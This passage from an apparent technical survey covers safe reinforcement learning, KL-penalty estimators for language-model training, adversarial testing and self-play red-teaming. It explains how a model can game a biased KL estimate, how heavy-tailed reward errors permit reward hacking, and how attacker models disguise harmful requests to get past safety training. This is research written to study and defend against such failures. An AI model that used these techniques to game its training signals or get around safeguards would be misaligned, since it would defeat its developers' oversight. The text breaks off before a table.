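and the intrinsic cost is the square root of the ten similarities added together. A state that coincides with one stored state and is far from the rest gets about 1. A state at distance 0.1 from all ten gets 0.95, and at distance 1 it gets 0.1. After rescaling, the program multiplies this number by a weight β and adds it to the ordinary cost in the Bellman target.

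The weight β rises when the critic's predictions are below the costs in sampled trajectories and falls when they are above. After update n, the program also multiplies β by γⁿ, so the intrinsic cost eventually vanishes. Gao and colleagues use this decay to prove that the estimates converge to the correct values in problems small enough to store those values in a table. But with γ = 0.99, the factor is below 0.01 by update 500, so as the formula stands, a hazard that the agent first meets late in training would receive almost no correction.

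Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four simulated robots with speed limits, running each method six times for 10 million steps. MICE substantially reduced violations while earning about the same reward as competing methods, and on the robots it stayed within the limit throughout training. Its critic's error approached zero, whereas training two critics and using the higher prediction reduced the underestimation but did not remove it, which they attribute to correlation between the two networks.

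Caution alone does not seem to explain the improvement. When Gao and colleagues replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant, reward fell, and a constant of 5 produced more violations than a constant of 3. This fits the earlier point about advantages, since raising every prediction equally doesn't help identify the dangerous action.

The agent gets no warning from the memory about a hazard it has never met. The danger buffer of intrinsic fear has the same limit. If all the robot's stored accidents happened on route B, an equally dangerous road that looks different to its sensors gets an intrinsic cost near zero. The memory is also weighted towards violations by recent policies, so a hazard that the agent has avoided for a long time may drop out. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing records where collecting unsafe examples is too expensive, which would help with hazards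 that appear in those records.

### Predicting a range of costs

COX-Q, the method of Li and Kooij, uses critics that predict a range of possible costs instead of one average. Each of five critics outputs, for example, 25 quantiles, which are cost levels spread evenly from the luckiest outcomes to the unluckiest. The program pools and sorts all 125, drops some of the lowest and trains the critics on the rest. If a pool of ten predictions is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9, the average is 2.5, and dropping the two lowest raises it to about 3.1. Dropping the lowest raises the average even when the critics agree, as long as they predict that costs vary, but it has no effect if every quantile is 0.

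Li and Kooij dropped the low quantiles of predicted cost only in their tests on robots with speed limits. In navigation tasks, where costs are rare, dropping too many quantiles can hinder learning, so they kept them all and based the policy update and λ on the higher half.

COX-Q also limits the agent's exploration. Off-policy agents often try actions somewhat beyond what the current policy would choose, in the direction where reward might be higher. COX-Q shortens that step so that the predicted cost stays within the limit:

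step = min(planned step, (d − predicted cost) / rate at which the predicted cost rises).

With a limit of 10, a predicted cost of 8 and a predicted rise of 4 per unit of step, the rule cuts a planned step of 1 to 0.5. If the true cost is already 11, the rule still allows 0.5, because it uses the predicted cost. Li and Kooij acknowledge that the rule can't control costs while the critic is inaccurate, especially early in training. On some tasks, they also adjusted the maximum step according to recently recorded costs as a partial safeguard.

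On the robots with speed limits, COX-Q soon had almost no cost in tests and kept training costs near or below the budget. In navigation, its critics underestimated costs early on and the agent exceeded the budget, but the error then shrank to about zero. Removing the exploration rule made little difference in navigation. Li and Kooij conclude that when costs are sparse, the main obstacle is underestimation, not exploration.

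They also trained agents to drive in simulated traffic. Each cell of the table gives the number of collisions in 2,000 test runs and, in brackets, the number of collisions and off-road exits during training.

| Scenario | PPO with PID multiplier | SAC-Lag | CAL | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 331 (3,697) | 194 (1,570) | 186 (1,544) | 99 (1,665) |
| Intersection | 183 (4,969) | 33 (1,755) | 23 (739) | 12 (1,123) |
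| T-junction | 195 (5,513) | 55 (1,965) | 36 (1,675) | 21 (1,794) |

COX-Q had the fewest test collisions of these four methods in every scenario, but CAL had fewer accidents during training. PPO, the on-policy method, did worst on both measures. However, all four trained for 512,000 steps, and on-policy methods usually need more. Each method had only one training run per scenario.

None of them met the limit, an average cost of 0.01 per episode, which Li and Kooij deliberately set close to zero. Each collision or off-road exit costs 10. Even in its best scenario, the intersection, COX-Q had 12 collisions and two off-road exits in 2,000 episodes, an average cost of 0.07.

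### Pessimism about unfamiliar actions

Tao and colleagues generate states and actions that a fixed log lacks and train the critic to predict high costs for them. Their method, FASP, works in four steps:

1. It labels each logged action by the highest discounted cost in the steps that follow, so an action shortly before a crash counts as unsafe even if its own cost is 0.
2. It trains a generator to produce states and actions like those in the log, given such a label and the cost still to come, and a classifier to pick out the unsafe ones.
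3. It then gives the generator values outside the range in the log. If the generator can't accurately reproduce the resulting state and action, the program treats them as unfamiliar.
4. It trains the cost critic with the Bellman update, while requiring its average prediction for the unsafe and unfamiliar examples to be at least a chosen threshold.

The program also lowers the predicted rewards of the same examples. Tao and colleagues report results that compare well with earlier methods, particularly on safety.

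The requirement in the last step applies to an average, so individual predictions can still be too low. With a threshold of 10, predictions of 0 and 20 for two unfamiliar actions average 10 and satisfy the requirement, and the policy can choose the action with the prediction of 0. Tao and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty raises every prediction above the threshold, but their formula divides by how often an action appears in the log, so it doesn't cover actions that never appear. The method also can't protect against unfamiliar actions that the generator doesn't produce.

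A different approach is to keep the policy close to the one that produced the log. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, first train a generative model to imitate the logged behaviour and then penalise the new policy for departing from it. They prove that the new policy's cost exceeds the logged policy's by at most

(c_max + γε) √(2D) / (1 − γ)²,

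where c_max is the highest cost of a step, D limits the KL divergence between the two policies in every state, and ε measures how much worse the logged policy's actions can be than the new one's.

This bound doesn't depend on the critic, but like CPO's similar bound, it is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and D = 0.01, it rules nothing out. Also, if the logged policy violates the constraint, staying close to that policy preserves the violation, as in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

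### Logs with almost no violations

In many dangerous settings, operators prevent violations while they collect data. Suppose an operator stops a robot whenever it is about to hit a wall. The log then contains states in which the robot is moving too fast to stop, all with a cost of 0. Nothing in this log would train a critic to predict a collision.

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, get the missing information from a written description of what counts as unsafe. Their method, PROCO, uses a language model to turn the description into a cost function that is meant to be stricter than the real constraint. A program checks that the function flags all of up to 100 known unsafe examples and an acceptable share of the safe log. If it doesn't, the language model writes a new version. PROCO also trains several models of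 how the world responds to actions. It uses these models to simulate short continuations from logged states, keeps those that end in a violation and uses them to train the critic.

This critic predicts the worst state ahead instead of a total cost. Let h be 1 in an unsafe state and −1 in a safe one. The target is

(1 − γ) h(s) + γ max(h(s), V(s′)),

and a positive value means that a violation is unavoidable. With γ = 0.99, an unsafe state has a value of 1. A safe state one step before an unavoidable violation gets −0.01 + 0.99 = 0.98, and the value stays above zero up to 68 steps before it. Where several models predict different next states, the program uses the worst one. The stricter cost function shortens the distance from a doomed state to one that counts as unsafe, so the models need to simulate fewer steps and accumulate less error.

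Xue and colleagues removed all violations from the logs of 17 simulated tasks and added PROCO to three existing offline methods. Rewards in the table are scaled so that 0 is the lowest in the log and 1 is the highest. Costs are divided by 10, and a task counts as safe if the result is at most 1.

| Existing method | Safe tasks, without → with PROCO | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
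| LSPC | 2 → 8 | 6.99 → 1.44 | 0.38 → 0.19 |
| CAPS | 1 → 12 | 4.96 → 0.69 | 0.38 → 0.11 |
| FISOR | 0 → 15 | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.14 |

CCAC, which has a pessimistic critic but uses no outside information, was safe on only three tasks. Its average cost was 12.55, although nearly half of that came from one task.

Making the policies safer greatly reduced their reward. Some of the lost reward was available only to unsafe policies, but on six of the 17 tasks FISOR with PROCO earned 0.03 or less, about as little as the worst trajectory in the log.

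PROCO requires that someone can describe the hazard and that the hazard can be recognised from the recorded state. Safety was poor when Xue and colleagues left out the check against known examples, and varied with the language model that wrote the cost function. Longer simulations made navigation less safe, because the world models were less accurate there. When only part of the original unsafe data was restored to the logs, PROCO remained much safer than FISOR alone. When all of it was restored, adding PROCO still improved safety but reduced reward.

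## Limits on divergence estimated from a language model's own samples

Learned reward and cost models are least reliable on text unlike their training data. Many developers therefore limit how far training can move a language model from a reference model, usually a copy saved before reinforcement learning began. According to Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* for its TRL training library, a model trained without such a limit may fill its answers with exclamation marks or emojis, or write high-scoring text unrelated to natural language.

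As in CPO, the usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, here summed over all possible answers y to a prompt x:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

Training then maximises reward minus β times the KL. β sets the penalty on divergence, just as λ sets the penalty on cost, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) note in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that training programs often adjust β to keep the KL near a target. No program can sum over every possible answer, so the KL is estimated from answers the model writes during training.

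### Three estimators and their gradients

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an answer's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Let r be the reference model's probability for the token written, divided by the trained model's. The standard estimators come from a blog post by Schulman (2020), *Approximating KL Divergence*:

k1 = −ln r

k2 = ½ (ln r)²

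k3 = r − 1 − ln r.

The average of k1 is the KL by definition, but single values can be negative. k2 is never negative, but its average generally differs from the KL. k3 is k1 plus r − 1, a term that averages zero, so k3 is unbiased. It is also never negative.

Suppose that at some step the trained model gives the end token a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.1. Otherwise the answer continues. The true KL at that step is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9 ≈ 1.76. The table also shows the slope that training gets from each estimator, which is how fast the KL appears to rise as the end token becomes more probable.

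| | k1 | k2 | k3 | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate if the answer ends | 2.20 | 2.41 | 1.31 | |
| Estimate if it continues | −2.20 | 2.41 | 5.80 | |
| Average estimate | 1.76 | 2.41 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| Slope with the estimate in the loss | 0 | 4.39 | 8.89 | 4.39 |
| Slope with the estimate in the reward | 4.39 | 0 | −4.49 | 4.39 |

There are two slopes because a change in the policy alters both the estimate for each token and how often each token occurs:

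∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇ln π].

Differentiating the estimate as part of the loss gives only the first term of the gradient, while subtracting it from the reward gives only the second. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that k1 has an average gradient of zero when used in the loss, so it doesn't restrain the model. The biased estimate k2 gives the right gradient there, while k3 gives the gradient of a different quantity, KL(π_ref‖π). In the reward, k3 can push the model in the wrong direction. In this example, it penalises continuing by 5.80 and ending by 1.31, so training makes the model end even more often.

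All three estimators are in use. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT uses k1, and *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) reports that Kimi k1.5 uses k2 and DeepSeekMath uses k3.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, at four values of β. With k3 in the reward, training partly or completely collapsed at every value. With k1 in the loss, some runs were unstable and the stable ones behaved as if there were no penalty. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, the 7-billion-parameter model scored higher with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, by a relative 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on science questions. These test scores don't measure how well each placement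 limited the divergence.

Tang and Munos measured the divergence itself. When an 8-billion-parameter model stayed close to its reference, training with the correct gradient and training with k3 in the loss gave about the same reward at the same KL. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate one with 70 billion, so it started far from its reference. The correct gradient reduced the KL, but k3 reduced it only slightly. The error in k3 therefore matters most when the model is far from its reference, which is also when a limit is most needed.

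### A forbidden end token

The averages in the table assume that text is sampled from the model's own probabilities. If a minimum-length setting forbids the end token, every answer continues and k1 is −2.20 each time, although the true KL is still 1.76. Subtracting β times −2.20 adds 2.20β to the reward. If the model's probability of ending rises to 0.99, the true KL rises to 2.22 but the estimate falls to −4.50, so the intended penalty raises the reward more as the model diverges further.

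Hugging Face's FAQ warns of this failure and adds that exploiting it can be much easier than learning the task. In the FAQ's minimum-length example, the model gives the end token a very low probability, which would make the log-ratio positive. But the FAQ correctly states the general condition that the estimate turns negative when the model writes tokens to which it assigns a lower probability than the reference does.

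Training exploits this differently depending on whether the estimate is in the loss or the reward. With k1 in the loss, the only way to lower the estimate is to make continuing less probable, so every update increases the drift. With k1 in the reward, an update tends to make continuing more probable, which reduces the drift at that step, but it also reinforces the earlier tokens that led there. Since the text so far is the state, the model can learn to game the estimate by steering its answers to states where it would stop and the reference would not.

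Top-k sampling, which allows only the k most probable tokens, has a similar flaw. With k = 1, a model can lower the probability of its most probable token from 0.8 to 0.4 and still write that token every time, provided no other token is more probable. If the reference gives that token a probability of 0.8, the estimate is ln(0.4/0.8) = −0.69.

Hugging Face recommends turning off minimum lengths and all such filters during training. Estimates from k3 are never negative, but they can still be wrong. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that k3 estimates neither KL(π‖π_ref) nor its reverse on tokens that were not sampled from π. In the example, the k3 estimate is 5.80 when the sampler forbids ending and 1.31 when it always picks the most probable token.

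A more direct remedy is to use the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just the one written. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) computes the exact KL at each position in a sampled answer and adds up the results. At the step in the example, this gives 1.76 whichever token follows, even if the sampler does not allow the answer to end there. The sampler still affects which positions the answer reaches, so the total can be wrong. In tests on a small model trained to write positive film reviews, this method's estimates varied least among those compared, while k3's variance was sometimes unbounded.

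### Text from an older copy of the model

Training programs often generate a large batch of answers and then make several updates from it. After the first update, the answers come from an older copy of the model, π_old. Even before the first update, the fast software that generates text and the software that trains the model can compute slightly different probabilities, as Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* explains.

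At the start of training, the older copy is usually the reference itself. Suppose updates on the first batch raise the probability of ending from 0.1 to 0.9, a far larger change than a real batch would cause. The batch still contains endings only 10 per cent of the time, so the average of k1 is

0.1 × 2.20 − 0.9 × 2.20 = −1.76.

The estimate has the wrong sign even though the sampler followed the old model's probabilities exactly. When the samples come from the reference, the average of k1 is −KL(π_ref‖π), which is never positive, so any drift looks like an improvement. The average of k3 is 5.35, about three times too high.

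Importance weights correct this by multiplying each estimate by π/π_old, which is 9 for ending and 1/9 for continuing:

0.1 × 9 × 2.20 − 0.9 × (1/9) × 2.20 = 1.76.

The Chinese company DeepSeek applies this weight to k3 in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), its report on the model. The weight also corrects the gradient. It depends on the policy, so differentiating it adds the term that differentiating k3 alone leaves out. On fresh samples, the resulting slope is the sum of the two k3 slopes in the table, which matches the correct slope apart from rounding.

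DeepSeek says it weights k3 because the unweighted version pushes too hard on tokens that have become much rarer in the trained model than in the reference. If a token has probability 0.1 in the reference and 0.0001 in the model, unweighted k3 pushes its probability back up with a strength proportional to the ratio of the two, r = 1,000. On fresh samples, the weighted version uses ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 instead. According to the report, the large pushes made updates noisy, and the damage accumulated until training became unstable. DeepSeek also keeps filters like top-k during training, but it records the excluded tokens and excludes the same ones when it computes the current model's probabilities.

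Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, identified the missing weight in GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. Their best corrected version scored 52 per cent on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, against 41 per cent for GRPO. But they also changed how the program caps large weights and regularly replaced the reference with a newer copy, so the comparison doesn't show how much the KL correction contributed.

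Bias alone doesn't predict which methods fail on older samples. Shah and colleagues tested their four placements, without a full correction, on text from copies that lagged well behind the model being trained. All four gave biased gradients, but training stayed stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. Training was unstable with the other two placements and with no penalty.

A weight for each token also corrects only the choice of that token. The text before it still comes from the older copy, the same substitution that Achiam and colleagues make in their surrogate. A full correction needs the product of the ratios over the whole answer, which is as unstable here as for other long trajectories. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, prove that for a broad class of updates, the best policy stays a stationary point of training only if the update uses these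 whole-answer weights or combines a KL penalty with a suitable baseline subtracted from the score, such as the average score over a group of answers to the same prompt.

Some developers now omit the penalty. Hugging Face's GRPO software sets the penalty's weight, β, to 0 by default, and Hugging Face cites several studies in which training worked without the penalty. DeepSeek found that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics. Omitting the penalty avoids errors in the KL estimate but also removes this limit on drift.

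### Rare extreme outputs under an accurate limit

Even an exact KL limit can leave room for serious harm. Suppose the reference model gives a disastrous answer to one prompt in a million, and the trained model gives it to one in 1,000 but is otherwise unchanged. The KL is

0.001 × ln 1,000 + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.999999) ≈ 0.006.

Suppose training raises the probability of a costly answer from one in a million to one in a thousand. If each such answer has a cost of 500, the expected cost rises from 0.0005 to 0.5. The KL from this change is less than 0.01, because the logarithm of the thousandfold increase is multiplied by the answer's new probability, 0.001. That would be hard to notice when the KL is kept between 0 and 10, as Hugging Face's FAQ recommends. The χ² divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues penalise would be about 1.

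Kwa and colleagues prove a more general result about rewards. A reward X has a heavy tail under the reference model if its chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every t > 0.

In that case, for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy has an average reward above the target and stays within the limit. The proof constructs a policy that makes rewards above a high threshold slightly more common. Suppose the reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³. Raising the chance of a reward above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in 1,000 adds at least 10 to the average, with a KL of about 0.02. Raising the chance of a reward above a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, with a KL of only 0.0003.

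A light tail prevents this. If the reward exceeds x with probability e^(−x), the same construction needs a KL of nearly 10 to add 10 to the average reward, however high the threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a light tail, the possible gain in reward shrinks to zero as the KL does.

The heavy-tail result matters because a learned reward is true quality plus an error. If the error has a heavy tail and true quality does not, a policy can get an enormous reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model while being no better than it. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The same mathematics applies to costs, so if the true cost has a heavy tail under the reference model, no KL limit above zero can bound the expected cost.

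The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. An answer with a chance of one in a trillion is unlikely to appear in any training batch, so training would have to reach it through a series of more common answers. A developer can rule out the problem for rewards by capping them, but Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to consider huge gains or losses. Similarly, if costs were capped at 1, an accident with a cost of 500 would count as 1.

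Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed rewards, using one model based on Pythia 1.4B and another called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

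Sampling rarely produces extreme rewards, so they also searched for token sequences with high Starling rewards, using a method designed to find text that defeats a model's safety training. The best sequence was so improbable that if the Llama model wrote it 1 per cent of the time, its KL would be 13.35 and its average reward would rise by only 0.026. Favouring ordinary high-scoring answers would raise the average reward far more for the same KL.

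The evidence suggests that heavy tails were not a problem in these two models, though the search covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Even with light tails, Kwa and colleagues' guarantee that optimisation improves true quality holds only if the reward's errors are independent of that quality, and they think real reward models violate this condition. They suggest that this dependence explains why too much optimisation against a learned reward made answers worse in earlier experiments.

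## Adversarial testing and training

Kwa and colleagues found their most extreme text by searching for it instead of waiting for a model to write it, and developers can look for unsafe behaviour in the same way. The estimates discussed so far mostly use situations that the agent, or an older policy, happened to reach. In adversarial testing, an evaluator chooses the situations and can place an agent next to a hazard it has learned to avoid.

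The evaluator may want to find a failure, estimate how often failures happen, or collect examples for training. Finding one failure only takes a good guess about where to look. To estimate the rate, the evaluator must also account for how unusual the chosen situations are. Training needs examples of every kind of failure, including those that are hard to find.

### Finding a failure

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested two kinds of simulated agent. One drove a car on randomly shaped tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body that started in a random pose and had to stay standing. The evaluator could choose the track or starting pose, but only from those the task could produce, and could not control chance events after the start.

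The typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. By the 3/n rule, random testing would need about 330,000 episodes, more than training took, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fall. A network would have had almost no examples of the finished agent's falls to learn from, so Uesato and colleagues used records from earlier in training, when the agent fell more often. Their network received the starting situation, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions, and predicted the probability of failure, f.

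To find a fall, the program drew 10,000 random poses, ran the agent from the one with the highest f, and repeated this with new poses until the agent fell. In driving, it drew 1,000 tracks at a time. The table gives the median, across five agents, of the expected number of episodes before the first failure.

| | Random testing | Repeating failures from training | Learned predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
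| Driving | 1,000 | not applicable | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 |

The median speed-up over random testing was 198-fold in driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. The expected time to find a fall dropped from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

Testing an agent on its old failures is simple and often worked well. One humanoid agent, however, had learned to handle every pose from which it had fallen in training but still fell from others. Retesting the old poses revealed no failures, so the researchers had to go back to random testing.

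### Recovering the true rate

The share of chosen situations that end in failure is far higher than the real failure rate. To correct for this, Uesato and colleagues used importance weights. If situation x occurs with probability P(x) in the real task and the evaluator tests it with probability Q(x), then

estimated rate = (1/n) Σ_i [P(x_i)/Q(x_i)] c_i,

where c_i is 1 if run i failed and 0 otherwise. The variance of this estimate depends on Σ_x P(x)² f(x)/Q(x), which is smallest when Q(x) is proportional to P(x)√f(x). The program can sample from this Q by drawing situations at random and keeping each with probability √f(x).

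Suppose 99 per cent of situations are easy, with one failure in a million runs, and 1 per cent are hard, with one failure in 100.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real situations | 99% | 1% |
| Failure probability, f | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| √f | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Share of tests | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Weight of each failure | 1.99 | 0.0199 |

The true failure rate is about 0.0001, and random testing needs about 26 times as many runs as this method to estimate it equally precisely. Sampling in proportion to f itself would put 99 per cent of the tests in hard situations, but the estimate would vary as much as under random testing because a failure in an easy situation would have a weight of about 100.

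In the experiments, estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, 95 per cent of the time, took 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000, and 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000. Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent from different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The version chosen using the weighted estimates failed less than a third as often as the one chosen by random testing. Later versions were not always safer, so choosing the last one would not have solved the problem.

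Importance weights are safer in adversarial testing than on logged data, because the developer freezes the agent before the evaluator draws any situations, and the weights depend only on those situations. The agent therefore cannot give its own failures a weight of zero. With logged data, training chooses the policy after seeing the records, so propensity overfitting is possible. A developer who uses these estimates to pick one of many versions still needs a fresh test of the chosen version, because of the winner's curse.

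### Failures that the predictor misses

An inaccurate f does not bias the weighted estimate, provided that f is above zero wherever the agent can fail, but it can make the estimate unreliable. Uesato and colleagues assume that earlier versions of an agent fail in similar ways to the final one. The earlier versions can fail far more often, because the method depends on which situations get the highest f, and multiplying every f by the same number changes neither the tests nor the weights.

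Suppose earlier versions struggled in only half of the hard situations, and the predictor gives the other half a failure probability of one in 10 billion. Only about one test in 30,000 then goes to that other half. A series of 1,000 tests would almost always miss that half and would then, on average, put the failure rate at about 0.00005, half the true rate.

Suppose the developer trains the agent on the failures found and removes them completely. The true rate falls to about 0.00005, and the typical estimate falls to 0.000001. The retraining made the agent safer and did not widen the gap between the true rate and the estimate, but the estimate has gone from half the true rate to about a fiftieth of it. It would have been gaming if the retrained agent had exchanged failures of the first kind for failures of the second, because the estimate would then have fallen without any gain in safety.

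Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may be too low when the predictor misses failures. They note that a predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates the chance of failure instead, and that their humanoid predictor also assigns higher failure probabilities to unfamiliar poses. They suggest running random tests alongside the adversarial ones, which at most doubles the work.

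### Training for the worst case in a set

A developer can also build the adversary into training. In robust constrained reinforcement learning, the adversary chooses the dynamics, T, which determine how the world responds to actions. The problem becomes

maximise min_T J_R(π, T) subject to max_T J_C(π, T) ≤ d,

where T ranges over a fixed uncertainty set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes this set as all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the data.

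For the delivery robot, suppose the accident rate on route B could be from 1 to 5 per 1,000 trips. The worst-case cost of always taking B is then 2.5, and the limit of 0.1 allows B on 4 per cent of trips instead of 20. The reward falls from 1.2 to 1.04 per trip. If the real rate turns out to be 10 per 1,000, the robot's cost is 0.2, twice the limit, because the range did not include that rate. A range that went up to 100 per 1,000 would have kept the cost within the limit, but would allow route B on only one trip in 500.

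Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, extend CPO to this problem. Each update of their method, robust constrained policy optimisation, has two steps:

1. The program searches the set for the dynamics that give the current policy the lowest reward, and improves the policy under those dynamics within a trust region.
2. It searches for the dynamics that are worst for the constraint, and changes the policy as little as possible to meet the constraint under them.

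The new policy may have a different worst case from the old one. The method's update does not account for this, just as CPO's does not account for the change in state visits. Sun and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting violation, but it is even looser than CPO's. With γ = 0.99, four actions and δ = 0.01, it allows a violation of more than 400,000 on a total that cannot exceed 100.

The experiments are more encouraging. The method met the constraint on a gambling problem and a small grid of slippery ice, while a method that ignored the uncertainty and one that ignored the constraint both violated it. All three met the constraint on a third problem. When noise was added to a task of collecting apples and avoiding bombs, the method earned much more reward than CPO and met the constraint.

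*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that Lagrange multipliers can fail in constrained problems where the model is uncertain. In its example, the agent earns reward in one state and safety credit in another. An action moves the agent from the first state to the second with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. Reward is lowest when the move usually succeeds, while safety credit is lowest when it usually fails.

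Suppose the worst-case credit must be at least 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.5, the best single policy takes the action about 42 per cent of the time and has a worst-case reward of 1.73. But whatever the value of λ, either always or never taking the action has a higher combined score. Never taking it breaks the requirement, and always taking it lowers the reward to 1.45. (The paper's own numbers require a credit of 1, which no policy can reach, but its conclusion holds for a requirement of 0.1.)

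Ma and colleagues' method therefore uses no multiplier. It reduces the violation when the policy is over the limit, raises the reward otherwise, and keeps the best acceptable policy found so far. In a grid that became slippery only after training, its policy took a longer route around the hazards, while the non-robust version's policy took the short route past them. The guarantee weakens as the uncertainty set grows, because the permitted violation and the possible loss of reward both increase.

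*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) replaces the set of dynamics with a second policy that acts alongside the agent and can choose actions specifically to cause constraint violations. It also uses a heavy penalty, applied only to violations, instead of multipliers.

### Changing what the agent sees

An adversary can alter the agent's sensor readings without changing the environment. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) studied small changes to these readings, of at most ε, in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. They note that the best policy under a cost limit usually reaches that limit exactly, so any change that raises the policy's cost causes a violation.

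One attacker searches for readings that lead the agent to actions with a high predicted cost, and another searches for readings that lead to actions with a high predicted reward. The second is dangerous because any policy that earns more reward than the best permitted one must break the cost limit. It is also hard to notice, since the agent's reward does not drop.

For adversarial training, the program collects trajectories with altered readings and uses them to update the policy and λ, so the cost it estimates during training is the cost under attack. It then updates the attacker. It increases ε gradually so that the agent can still explore at first. The table shows results before and after training against the cost-seeking attacker.

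| Task | Reward without attack | Cost under cost-seeking attack | Cost under reward-seeking attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 → 506 | 184 → 0.0 | 184 → 0.02 |
| Drone-Run | 346 → 263 | 79 → 3.0 | 79 → 13.5 |
| Ant-Run | 703 → 615 | 66 → 2.2 | 121 → 5.3 |
| Car-Circle | 447 → 270 | 39 → 1.4 | 89 → 9.0 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 → 310 | 24 → 0.9 | 20 → 11.2 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 → 122 | 67 → 1.9 | 81 → 9.0 |

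Costs fell in every case. Training with random noise did not work as well, and on Car-Run it left the cost under attack at 184. But the adversarially trained agents also became more cautious without an attack, and their reward fell by 10 per cent on Car-Run and by 56 per cent on Drone-Circle.

In theory, a policy that is safe against the cost-maximising attacker is safe against every attack of the same size, because no other attack can cause a higher cost. In the table, however, the reward-seeking attack causes a higher cost than the cost-seeking attack on every task after training, so the cost-seeking attacker did not find the most costly attack. It relies on a learned cost critic and can miss an attack whose cost the critic underestimates.

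Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, object that earlier defences treat the changes at each step as unrelated, whereas real disturbances can build up over time. Their cost critic learns from the target

C + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum covers every action the policy might take if its reading of s′ were slightly wrong. Noise in the critic then tends to make predictions too high, which is the safer direction for a constraint. (The paper's training formula has a minimum in place of the maximum, which contradicts its own definition.) Across four tasks, the method reduced costs under attacks that build up over time by as much as 191 times.

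### Language models trained against an attacker

For language models, the adversary is usually another model that rewrites requests. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents Self-RedTeam, a method in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker disguises a harmful request or makes a harmless one look suspicious, and the defender answers it. A separate judge model labels the answer, and the attacker wins if the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything.

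The paper proves that if neither the attacker nor the defender can improve any further, every answer is safe according to the judge. The defender can always refuse, which scores 0, so its score at that point is at least 0. If any request led to a score below 0, the attacker would switch to that request. Real training only approximates this endpoint.

Self-RedTeam trains an attacker and a defender together. On one benchmark of disguised harmful requests, it reduced a 14-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful answers from 74 to 37 per cent. Training the defender on a fixed set of attacks left the rate at 51 per cent, even though that defender became almost perfect on its training attacks. An attacker trained against a fixed defender also did poorly, using a single tactic in 86 per cent of its attacks. When both were trained together, no tactic made up more than 30 per cent of attacks.

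Self-RedTeam trains on single requests, and it helped much less against attacks spread over a conversation. It lowered the success rate of those attacks against the 14-billion-parameter model from 76 to 66 per cent.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, train the attacker and the defender as separate models, arguing that a model able to write harmful attacks can't be a safe defender. Their method, AdvGame, rewards the attacker for making the defender treat a harmful request as harmless, or the reverse. If every failure by the defender counted, the attacker could win by making it write gibberish. A judge compares two answers instead of scoring each one.

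The next table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against a 7-billion-parameter model. The adaptive attacks were adjusted to each defended model.

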